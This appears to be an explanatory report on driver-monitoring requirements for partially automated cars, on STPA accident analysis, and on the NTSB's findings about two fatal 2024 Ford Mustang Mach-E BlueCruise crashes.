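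Euro NCAP tries to limit the annoyance. Its test drivers note irrelevant alerts on public roads, and it can withhold points from a feature that drivers would find unacceptable. When a driver looks too long at a mirror or the instrument panel, the car earns points only for adjusting its safety systems, not for warning the driver. If the car makes such adjustments, Euro NCAP also allows the driver to acknowledge the first distraction warning and receive no more until the next journey. That should stop some people from switching the monitoring off, but it also silences the warnings for a driver who has just been distracted.

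The adjustments are a promising use of the camera because they don't depend on the driver's response. Within a second of the driver looking away, the car must make its collision warning, its emergency braking or both act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than they would for an attentive driver. At 80 km/h, the car covers 4.4 metres in that time. If it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², starting 4.4 metres sooner lets it stop just short of an obstacle it would otherwise have hit at 30 km/h. This works only if the car detects the obstacle, which neither Ford's braking system nor its cruise control did in the two fatal crashes.

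### What the rules require

Two of the main sets of requirements are ratings, which carmakers can ignore if they accept a worse score. Euro NCAP's rating covers distraction in any driving. If a car offers assisted driving, its driver monitoring counts towards its stars only if the car also earns, in a separate assessment, at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half the points for letting the driver steer along with the system. That assessment, Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), caps the credit for assistance at the score for keeping the driver engaged, so a car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60. The IIHS published its own rating of safeguards for partial automation in March 2024, and checks whether a system notices a phone-sized object in the driver's hand or a weight on the steering wheel.

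The others are legal requirements. UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. The EU separately requires a distraction warning in new cars, whether or not any automation is on. This rule has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

China released a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). By then, 70% of new passenger cars in China had these systems, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements* describes continuous checks on the driver's hands and eyes. An earlier proposal, reported by the news site EVMagz, included temporary lockouts for drivers who repeatedly misuse a system.

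| Requirement | Time limits | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP rating, 2026 | One look away of 3–4 s, or 10 s in total within 30 s | Immediate warning and more sensitive safety systems; a slowdown or stop if the driver does not respond |
| IIHS rating, 2024 | Two kinds of alert within 10 s; a third kind, or slowing, within 20 s | The car slows, and the driver cannot use the automation again on that drive |
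| UN Regulation 171, 2024 text | 5 s with eyes off the road or, where the system requires hands on the wheel, with hands off | Stronger alerts, then a controlled stop; lockout until restart after repeated failures to respond |
| EU distraction warning | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more; 6 s at 20–50 km/h | Warning |
| China, from 1 January 2027 | Separate limits for hands and eyes, in the draft for approval | Graded warnings in that draft; disengagement and temporary lockouts in the earlier proposal |
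| US federal law | None | None |

The limits are not directly comparable because the rules define looking away differently and start timing it from different points. Still, Ford's five-second limit for a single look away would be too long for Euro NCAP's rating and for the EU's rule at motorway speeds.

Euro NCAP also has the most detailed rules for what happens when a driver never looks up. The car may treat a driver as unresponsive three seconds after a distraction warning, and must begin its emergency manoeuvre within five seconds of starting a distinct final warning. If the final warning follows at once, the manoeuvre can begin up to about 12 seconds after the driver looks away. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 400 metres in that time before it began to slow down.

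When the NTSB reported in March 2026, no US federal standard required a Level 2 car to monitor its driver. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving these systems. In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommended that in-car devices not require glances longer than two seconds, but that guidance applies to screen design, not to drivers. NHTSA has also missed Congress's deadline for requiring new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. The Mach-E's camera does not check for impairment or drowsiness.

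In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never responded, and NHTSA was still doing research in late 2025. In letters, the NTSB (2026) has since asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep glances away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. Neither NHTSA nor Ford has to comply, because the NTSB can only make recommendations.

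### Devices that owners add themselves

New-car rules also do little about automation that owners install later. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Comma.ai devices and the openpilot software they run, according to Castillo's *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (2026). Openpilot can steer and control the speed of cars from many manufacturers. The devices are in more than 30,000 vehicles, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*.

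The investigation covers five crashes in which equipped cars hit slow or stopped vehicles in their lane, killing three people and injuring eleven. NHTSA says the system was powered on or engaged in more than one of them. The agency has not established whether the devices caused the crashes or what the drivers were looking at.

NHTSA also wants to know whether the drivers were using modified versions of the software, which is open source. Someone who can modify how the software steers a car can probably also change when it sends alerts or turn off driver monitoring. Euro NCAP gives no points for driver monitoring if the driver can adjust its sensitivity, but it tests cars as manufacturers deliver them.

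## Analysing accidents as failures of control

A crash in a car running openpilot may involve decisions by the driver, the carmaker, the company that sold the device and perhaps someone who changed its software. It can happen even if no part failed and everyone did what seemed reasonable to them. An investigator who looks only for a failed part or a careless person can miss how these decisions combined.

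### What a chain of events leaves out

Accident analysts have traditionally described accidents as chains of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. An engineer can prevent the accident by breaking the chain at some point. Two standard methods use this model. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with each part, lists how it could fail and works forward to the consequences.

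Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, objects that analysts have too much freedom in choosing the links in a chain of events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilot wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart labelled R, so he typed R into the navigation computer. The computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, the mismatch between chart and computer, the airline's training and the lack of an international standard for such databases. Each could stand as a complete explanation, and the analyst's choice among them largely determines who is blamed.

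Her stronger objection is that accidents can happen when no part has failed. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day, the computer had just added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because every part worked as specified.

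The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a less harmful example involving cars. A rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled them. The cars could not be driven away at the other end, and the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived.

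Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which she later expanded into a book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STAMP starts from safety constraints, the conditions that must hold for a system to stay safe. At the chemical plant, the constraint was that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. An accident happens when the people and machines in control do not enforce such a constraint. Broken parts still matter, but as one kind of disturbance that the controls should have handled.

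Good investigators already look beyond the last event. Without using STAMP, the NTSB blamed both the operator and Uber's supervision for the Tempe crash. Analysts who use STAMP still have to decide where the system ends and which constraints it should have had, and after an accident it is easy to think of a constraint that would have prevented it. In practice, STAMP gives them a standard set of places to look, many of them far removed from the driver.

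### From the brakes to the regulator

Leveson arranges these places in a control structure, a hierarchy in which each level constrains the one below and gets feedback from it. The structure for a partially automated car in the United States might look like this.

| Controller | How it controls the level below | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Laws, and funding for regulators | Hearings, government reports, accidents |
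| Regulator | Standards, investigations, recalls | Crash reports, complaints |
| Carmaker | The car's design, software updates, the owner's manual | Test results, data from cars on the road |
| Driver | Settings, pedals, steering wheel | The view ahead, the car's motion, displays and alerts |
| Automation | Commands to the brakes, motor and steering | Radar, cameras, wheel-speed sensors |

The driver can also bypass the automation and work the brakes directly. A camera that watches the driver adds a loop in the other direction.

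Every controller in the table needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and a process model. A regulator's process model can be wrong, as a driver's can, for example if the regulator believes that drivers watch the road because the manual tells them to. The levels differ most in speed. Leveson points out that standards can take years to write or change, so they may lag behind the technology. A driver's control loop runs in seconds, so lower levels often have to make up for constraints that higher levels have not yet set.

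A loop at any level can break in the same few places.

| Where the loop breaks | Example |
|---|---|
| Feedback is missing, late or wrong | At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed the electrical command to a valve and not the valve's position |
| The process model is wrong | Drivers on the Volvo test track expected the car to avoid the obstacle |
| Nothing carries out the action | Drivers in the backup experiment by Cabrall and colleagues steered or braked, but the car kept control |
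| Controllers conflict | On an Airbus A320 near Bangalore, one pilot turned off his flight director and wrongly assumed that the other had done the same |

A controller can also choose badly despite having accurate information and a working brake. Leveson counts this as a flaw in the control algorithm, the rule a controller uses to choose an action based on its information.

When two controllers can brake a car, conflict between them deserves particular attention. Leveson cites a steel industry study in which Jacques Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where different groups worked on the same thing, although these areas accounted for a small part of the plant's activity. In such areas, each controller can assume that the other is dealing with a problem.

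### The four steps of STPA

Analysts use STAMP in two main ways. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is for accidents that have already happened. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is for finding hazards in a design, preferably before anyone builds it. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would cause a loss in the worst surroundings, such as two aircraft flying too close together. "Brake failure" is only a possible cause of a hazard.
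2. Draw the control structure, with its control actions and feedback.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur, or why a safe action might have no effect.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to provide it when it is needed, or may provide it when it is dangerous. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. An action that lasts for some time, such as braking, may stop too soon or go on too long. Leveson and Thomas state that these categories are provably complete. Braking with too little force, or on one side only, falls into the second category.

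In each entry, the analyst has to describe the actual situation that makes the action dangerous. For example, "the car brakes hard when the lane is clear" is correct and leaves the analyst free to find other causes later. "The car brakes when it wrongly believes there is an obstacle" is a mistake at this step because it already contains a cause.

### Braking for a vehicle ahead

An imaginary car has a hands-free mode for motorways, but the driver must still watch the road. The car's cruise control brakes at up to 3.5 m/s², and pressing the brake pedal switches it off. The loss to prevent is death or injury. One hazard is that the car gets too close to a vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it. Another is that the car slows too suddenly for the traffic behind to avoid it.

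Both the car and the driver can brake, so the third step produces two columns.

| Kind of unsafe action | Car as controller | Driver as controller |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not brake when closing on a stopped vehicle in its lane | Does not brake when closing on a stopped vehicle that the car is not braking for |
| Provided when unsafe | Brakes hard when the lane is clear and traffic is close behind | Presses the pedal lightly while the car is braking harder, which cancels the car's braking |
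| Wrong time or order | Starts braking when it is too close to stop | Starts braking too late after waiting to see what the car will do |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Releases the brakes when its sensors lose the vehicle ahead | Lifts off the pedal while still closing, although cruise control is now off |

STPA is a worst-case method, so Leveson and Thomas do not allow an engineer to delete an unsafe action from the list just because a safeguard exists. "Car does not brake" stays on the list even though the driver could brake instead. The driver's lapses also stay, even if the car has emergency braking.

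The entry about waiting shows why the two columns belong together. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, the car needs 129 metres to stop with its own gentle braking, while a driver braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs 56 metres. If the driver expects the car to brake, the first sign of trouble is that it has not started braking with 129 metres left. The driver then has 72 metres, or 2.4 seconds, to notice and start braking hard.

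In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons why control might fail. The car may not brake because its software ignores stationary objects at high speed, or because a lorry hid the stopped vehicle until the lorry changed lanes. It may also send the right braking command but fail to stop in time because the road is icy. The driver may not step in because they are looking at a phone, or because they see the stopped vehicle but expect the car to brake for it, as it has always slowed for moving traffic. If the display looks the same whether or not the car has detected the vehicle, it gives the driver no reason to doubt that the car will brake.

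To turn these scenarios into requirements, the designer can reuse the stopping-distance formula for takeovers, with t now the car's own reaction time. The result must not exceed R, the distance at which the sensors reliably detect a stopped vehicle:

vt + v² / (2a) ≤ R

With a range of 100 metres, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 3.5 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 89 km/h. Three requirements for the imaginary car could then be:

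1. The car must not offer hands-free driving above the speed at which it can stop within its reliable detection range.
2. If the car detects something ahead but is not confident enough to brake, it must warn the driver at once.
3. Pressing the brake pedal must never reduce the total braking while the car is closing on a vehicle.

The warning alone would be a weak safeguard. At 89 km/h, a driver warned 100 metres from the stopped vehicle has about 2.5 seconds before hard braking must begin. That is slightly less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined. An analysis of failed parts can easily miss the pedal requirement, because the pedal, the cruise control and the brakes all work as designed.

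### Comparisons with older methods

Published comparisons of STPA with older methods are less one-sided than Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, examined a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, including 13 found with both. Each method therefore missed eight or nine hazards found with the other, and they concluded that the results were similar. In their STPA, they also treated safeguards differently from the handbook, rating a missing collision warning as negligible because automatic braking would still prevent the crash if everything else worked. This is a single case study, and a different analyst might have produced a different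 list with either method.

STPA had a clearer advantage in an experiment. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups, which used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA took these beginners longer but produced more distinct software safety requirements. This count does not measure how many of the requirements would prevent an accident.

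A comparison at a fertilizer plant came closer to testing that. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes the study, which Kamran Jamal and others published in 2022. Before the plant opened, an experienced team examined its carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, a method in which analysts consider how a process could deviate from its design. The team produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut a gas supply valve when another unit tripped, and this gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. It found the problem in less than half the time, with fewer than half as many people.

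This result is impressive, but it concerns one incident at one plant. The comparison was also biased against HAZOP, because the researchers could only use an incident that HAZOP had missed. A fairer test would include flaws that each method had missed. Leveson concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and adds that many of them compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners.

Aviation regulators have also tried the method. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project that included about 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Participants used STPA on real systems and found flaws that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked. Most also believed it would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but this is weaker evidence because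 the crashes had made those problems famous years earlier. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he was not a neutral judge.

### A place in car safety standards

The car industry already uses STPA widely, according to Leveson. In 2022, SAE International published J3187, a recommended practice for applying it to cars. Carmakers also work with two international standards that divide hazards by their origin. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 describes STPA as one possible method, which fits because both address accidents in which nothing breaks.

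STPA fits ISO 26262 less well because it doesn't produce the ratings the standard requires. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. An event that most drivers could control gets a lower rating and so less demanding safety requirements. Some researchers have therefore combined STPA with an FMEA worksheet to meet the standard's requirements for early design, and tried the combined method on a fuel gauge.

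For partial automation, an ISO 26262 analyst can count a driver's likely intervention in the design's favour, while an STPA analyst must keep the unsafe action on the list and ask why the driver might not intervene. The experiments on attention and trust are a reason to be careful about counting on that intervention.

### Effort, analysts and missing probabilities

STPA can produce more material than analysts can handle at once. If a system has 40 control actions, and each can be unsafe in four ways and in three situations for each way, the analysis lists 480 unsafe control actions, each of which needs its own scenarios. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to decide which to handle first, using electric air taxis as its example. Okamura, Lavesson and Gorschek, in *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (2025), use AI models to support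 the analysis.

Whether STPA takes longer than other methods probably depends on who does it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students applied it slowly, while the experts at the fertilizer plant applied it quickly. Thomas and Van Houdt advise having a facilitator who has led large STPA projects, usually for years, and warn that success is limited without one. They also found that FAA staff did not yet have enough experience to judge STPA work that manufacturers might submit.

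Even if the four categories are logically complete, the list of dangerous situations can still miss some, because it also depends on what the analysts know. The categories prompt them to consider braking that stops too soon, but someone on the team has to know that a light press of the pedal cancels cruise control.

Leveson deliberately leaves out probabilities and defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, because she thinks software and people do not fail at random as a worn valve does. She is right that a failure rate for software can be meaningless when the software does exactly what its designers wanted. But designers still have to choose between hazards. If the imaginary car could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 3.5, its highest safe speed would rise from 89 to about 130 km/h, but any false alarm would be more dangerous for the traffic behind. To set the braking force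 and the threshold for using it, the designer needs to know how often each kind of error occurs. STPA identifies the trade-off, but the error rates have to come from testing or from data on cars in use.

### Looking inside the human controller

Leveson and Thomas write that the analysis treats people the same way as other components. This helps by making engineers who would otherwise leave the driver out include the driver in the same diagram as the brakes, but it also makes the account of the driver rather crude. One standard cause in the handbook is that a controller receives correct information but "interprets it incorrectly or ignores it". This covers the vigilance decrement, complacency and shrunken attention, although each calls for a different remedy. Leveson made clear in 2004 that she was specifying the information a mental model must contain and had no theory of how mental models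 work.

Megan France, then at MIT, addressed part of this problem in 2017 with an extension called Engineering for Humans. For each unsafe human action, the analyst considers how the person chose it, what they believed, and how they came to believe it. France sorts these beliefs into those about the machine's present state, those about how it behaves, and those about the surroundings.

The analyst would record that the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at had a correct belief about their surroundings but a wrong one about how the car behaves. That is more useful to a designer than "the driver did not brake". The extension still depends on psychology, because it does not show how many minutes of smooth driving it takes for a driver to start trusting a car too much.

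Kip Johnson, also at MIT, extended STPA in 2017 to cover coordination between controllers. This matters for a car because an analyst who examines the driver and the automation separately can find that each behaves sensibly, even when each is waiting for the other to brake.

*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) applies the method to communication between the car and the driver, and includes unsafe actions by both. The car may give too much information, explain nothing or inform the driver too late. The driver may ignore the information or not ask for control after the car has left the conditions it can handle. The car may also not respond when the driver does ask. Treating a message as a control action is helpful because the analyst then has to consider when it arrives and how much it contains, as well as whether the car sends it.

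Other researchers are adapting STPA to machines whose control algorithm nobody wrote by hand. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the method's steps for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) applies the same approach to how people could lose control of AI systems more generally. An analyst can look for a mistaken rule in the imaginary car's cruise control by reading its specification. With a trained controller, the analyst may have to infer the rule from what the car does, and a test drive covers only a few of the situations in which the car might brake too late.

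## Two fatal Ford crashes traced through their control loops

The analysis of the imaginary car looked for ways a car and its driver might both fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. In early 2024, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles within eight days of each other. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away, and three people died, all of them drivers of the stopped vehicles. The NTSB's report of 31 March 2026 contains enough recorded data to follow most of the control loops and find where they broke.

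### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following the central screen's directions to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

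The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times Texas's legal limit for driving. That may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not determine why.

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a broken-down Toyota Prius was standing in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help and was getting out, and the Prius's driver was on foot beside him. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. Then the Ford ran into the Elantra at 72.4 mph, and both men died.

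The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She also had cannabis in her blood, though the test could not show whether it was still affecting her.

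### Why neither car braked

Each Ford had two functions that could have braked for a stopped vehicle, adaptive cruise control (ACC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB). Ford designed the ACC to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, so that it would not brake hard for a sign or a bridge. The risk of braking for the wrong object grows with speed, because a faster car must detect its target from further away, where the sensors are more likely to choose wrongly. A car travelling at 74.7 mph needs about 160 metres to stop with the gentle braking assumed for the imaginary car.

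Ford's reason for the limit is sound, but Ford also allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, drivers could therefore take their hands off the wheel even though the cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle, and the manual did not mention this.

That left automatic emergency braking (AEB), which, according to the manual, can detect stationary vehicles and works up to the car's top speed, although darkness can make it less effective. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of AEB to brake for a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed. In both crashes, the driver was therefore the only controller that Ford could have expected to brake.

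The Philadelphia car recorded how its sensors classified the road ahead in the last two seconds before the crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates only if the combined radar and camera data reach a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Time before impact | What the combined data indicated | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis | 0 |
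| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | 0 |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead | 0 |

The camera never identified a threat, so the late detection probably came from radar alone. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up reflections from bridges and barriers. Carmakers may therefore delay or rule out emergency braking when only the radar has found something stationary. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio the equivalent recorder stored nothing, so nobody knows whether that car's sensors detected the Honda.

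The Mach-E had done well in safety ratings, but none of the tests behind them covered this situation. The US government and the IIHS tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph.

### What the new braking standard will require

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which makes AEB compulsory on new cars and light trucks, most of which must comply by September 2029. They will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night with dipped headlights. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes only have to come on before impact, and the rule does not specify how much they must slow the car.

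Both Fords were in this upper range, where the benefit is uncertain. The NTSB calculated that a car at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, would still hit the stopped vehicle, but at about 39 mph. In a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. But a car that began braking only just before impact would also satisfy the rule. The standard would have made a clearer difference in Philadelphia if the Ford had been keeping to the 45 mph limit, because the standard would then have required it to avoid hitting the Elantra.

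### The drivers' last seconds

The stopping formula used earlier for takeovers also gives the last moment at which a driver could have braked to a stop. With the hardest braking a dry road normally allows, 9.8 m/s², and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure, the San Antonio driver had to start

0.2 + v / (2a) = 0.2 + 33.4 / 19.6 ≈ 1.9 seconds

before impact, when the Honda was about 63 metres away. The camera on the steering column recorded where he was looking.

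| Time before impact | Looking at | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 s | Central screen | 167 m |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Central screen | 107 m |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Central screen | 40 m |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | 7 m |

The deadline for braking to a full stop passed during the driver's longest look at the screen. The last glance at the road that could have let him stop in time began 3.6 seconds before impact. In a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers took on average 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short look inside the car and 2 seconds after a long one. If the San Antonio driver had responded that quickly after the start of his glance, he would have begun braking between 2.1 and 1.6 seconds before impact. He would have stopped in time if he had braked at the earlier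 point, or hit the Honda at about 30 mph if he had braked at the later one.

That assumes he recognised the Honda as stationary in a glance of 0.4 seconds, on a quiet road where he had no reason to expect a stopped vehicle. Such glances are unreliable. In a laboratory experiment where only 1% of brief road scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards. (Another passage of the NTSB's report puts his looks at the road at 0.4 seconds in total, not the full second shown here, which would have given him even less chance.)

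He had a better opportunity earlier, when the second of his two distraction alerts sounded 8 seconds before impact. The Honda was then about 270 metres away and in plain view. If he had looked up and kept looking, he would have had several seconds to spare.

The Philadelphia driver's gaze data are much less useful. The software placed her gaze on the windshield for the whole five seconds, but she was probably looking at a phone held in front of it, so nobody can say when she last saw the road.

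The NTSB also did not establish how long the Elantra was visible to her. At her speed, the shape of the road allowed a view of about five seconds, but the Genesis blocked it for part of that time. Her car's record of the traffic ahead covers only the last two seconds, and by then the Genesis had moved over.

Suppose the Philadelphia driver could first have seen the Elantra two seconds before impact, from 64 metres away. At about 72 mph, she would have had roughly 0.15 seconds to begin full braking. At 45 mph, she would have taken 3.2 seconds to cover the same distance and had about two seconds to begin full braking. The NTSB found that both drivers had "adequate opportunity" to respond. This finding is well supported for San Antonio. For Philadelphia, the NTSB assumed an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit, so the finding could be wrong for anyone driving at 72 mph, although the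 swerving Genesis would itself have been a warning.

### How Ford and the regulator found out

The company's control loop runs much more slowly. Ford can change BlueCruise if it learns that something is wrong, but it learned of both crashes largely by chance. It learned of the first from a post the driver wrote two weeks later on an owners' forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the second after a month, when a police officer asked the NTSB whether it had experience with BlueCruise and the NTSB contacted Ford.

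The cars had several recorders and data links, but each had gaps.

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Last 5 s of speed, braking and steering | Last 5 s of speed, braking and steering |
| Driver monitoring module | Last 5 s of gaze | Last 5 s of gaze |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 s before impact |
| Continuous driving data sent to Ford | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
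| Automatic emergency call | None, probably because the driver had not switched the feature on | Made, but without any information about BlueCruise |

The police could read the airbag modules themselves, but these do not record whether BlueCruise is on. Ford had to decode the other data, using a supplier's special tool for the gaze data. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have confirmed that the cars were driving hands-free. The data that Ford's cars continuously send to the company do not include whether an airbag has inflated, the most obvious sign of a serious crash.

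NHTSA's crash counts depend on what carmakers know. Since 2021 the agency has required them to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or an airbag inflated, if a Level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025 Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and Ford had submitted 35. These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous each system is, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways. 83% of Tesla's reports came from data sent by its cars, while such data were the listed source for only two of Ford's.

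By a rough calculation from the NTSB's percentages, Tesla's share falls to a little over half if we leave out every crash that a carmaker learned about from its cars' data. Differences in how carmakers detect crashes therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest could reflect how many cars each company has on the road, how much their owners use the system, or how well the system works, and the database can't be used to separate these factors.

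Better recorders would help, but US rules have barely changed. In 2024 NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it didn't require any data on automation. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider such a requirement. The EU has required new models to record the state of their accident-avoidance systems since 2022, and all new cars to do so since July 2024.

### The probable causes, and what they leave out

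The NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond first in both of its official findings of cause. In San Antonio, the driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too much on the automation. The Honda's position in the lane and the system's inability to detect the Honda also contributed. In Philadelphia, the driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. The distraction again stemmed from overreliance on the automation. Her speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to the car's speed-limiting function also contributed.

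That function, Intelligent ACC, reads speed limits from signs and maps and adjusts the cruising speed to match. Drivers can leave it off while using BlueCruise, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia car was going faster than the 65 mph this setting allows in a 45 mph zone, so the NTSB inferred that Intelligent ACC was off. If it had been on at that setting, the car could still have approached the Elantra at 65 mph.

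Beyond the official causes, the NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers disable automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, though neither driver had done so, and for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits. It also found serious weaknesses in the driver monitoring, which rated both drivers attentive until they crashed.

One way to weigh the drivers' part against the design's is to ask what each change might have achieved.

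| Change | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the speed limit | Little, since he was only about 5 mph over | More time to react, and a better chance that the car would brake |
| AEB that meets FMVSS 127 | Some braking, by an unknown amount | The same at 72 mph; no collision at 45 mph |
| Alerts that add up short glances | Probably another alert | Nothing while she held the phone in front of the road |
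| A car that a drunk driver cannot start | No effect on the Ford | No crash involving this driver |

The rule in the last row would not have kept the Honda off the road either, because it would cover only new cars and the Honda was built in 1999.

The Philadelphia crash is the weaker case against BlueCruise. A drunk driver using a phone at 72 mph in a work zone is dangerous in any car, and nobody knows whether she would have driven more carefully, or at all, without automation. The San Antonio crash is harder to blame on the driver alone. He was apparently sober, knew the car well and was barely speeding. In the last five seconds, he never looked at the screen for longer than the two seconds at a time that NHTSA's guidance for in-car devices allows. He was careless in an ordinary way, and the design tolerated this at a speed where it depended on him completely. Yet the official cause names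 Ford only in the Philadelphia crash.

Good drivers can also rely too much on automation. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said she uses ACC in her own Subaru but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted."

Ford had evidence of the problem before it sold the system. Company documents from 2018 and 2019 showed that some test drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80% of participants in an early trial with General Motors' Super Cruise missed important cues that the system had disengaged. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before launch and has since found no sign of confusion in customer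 feedback or its own research.

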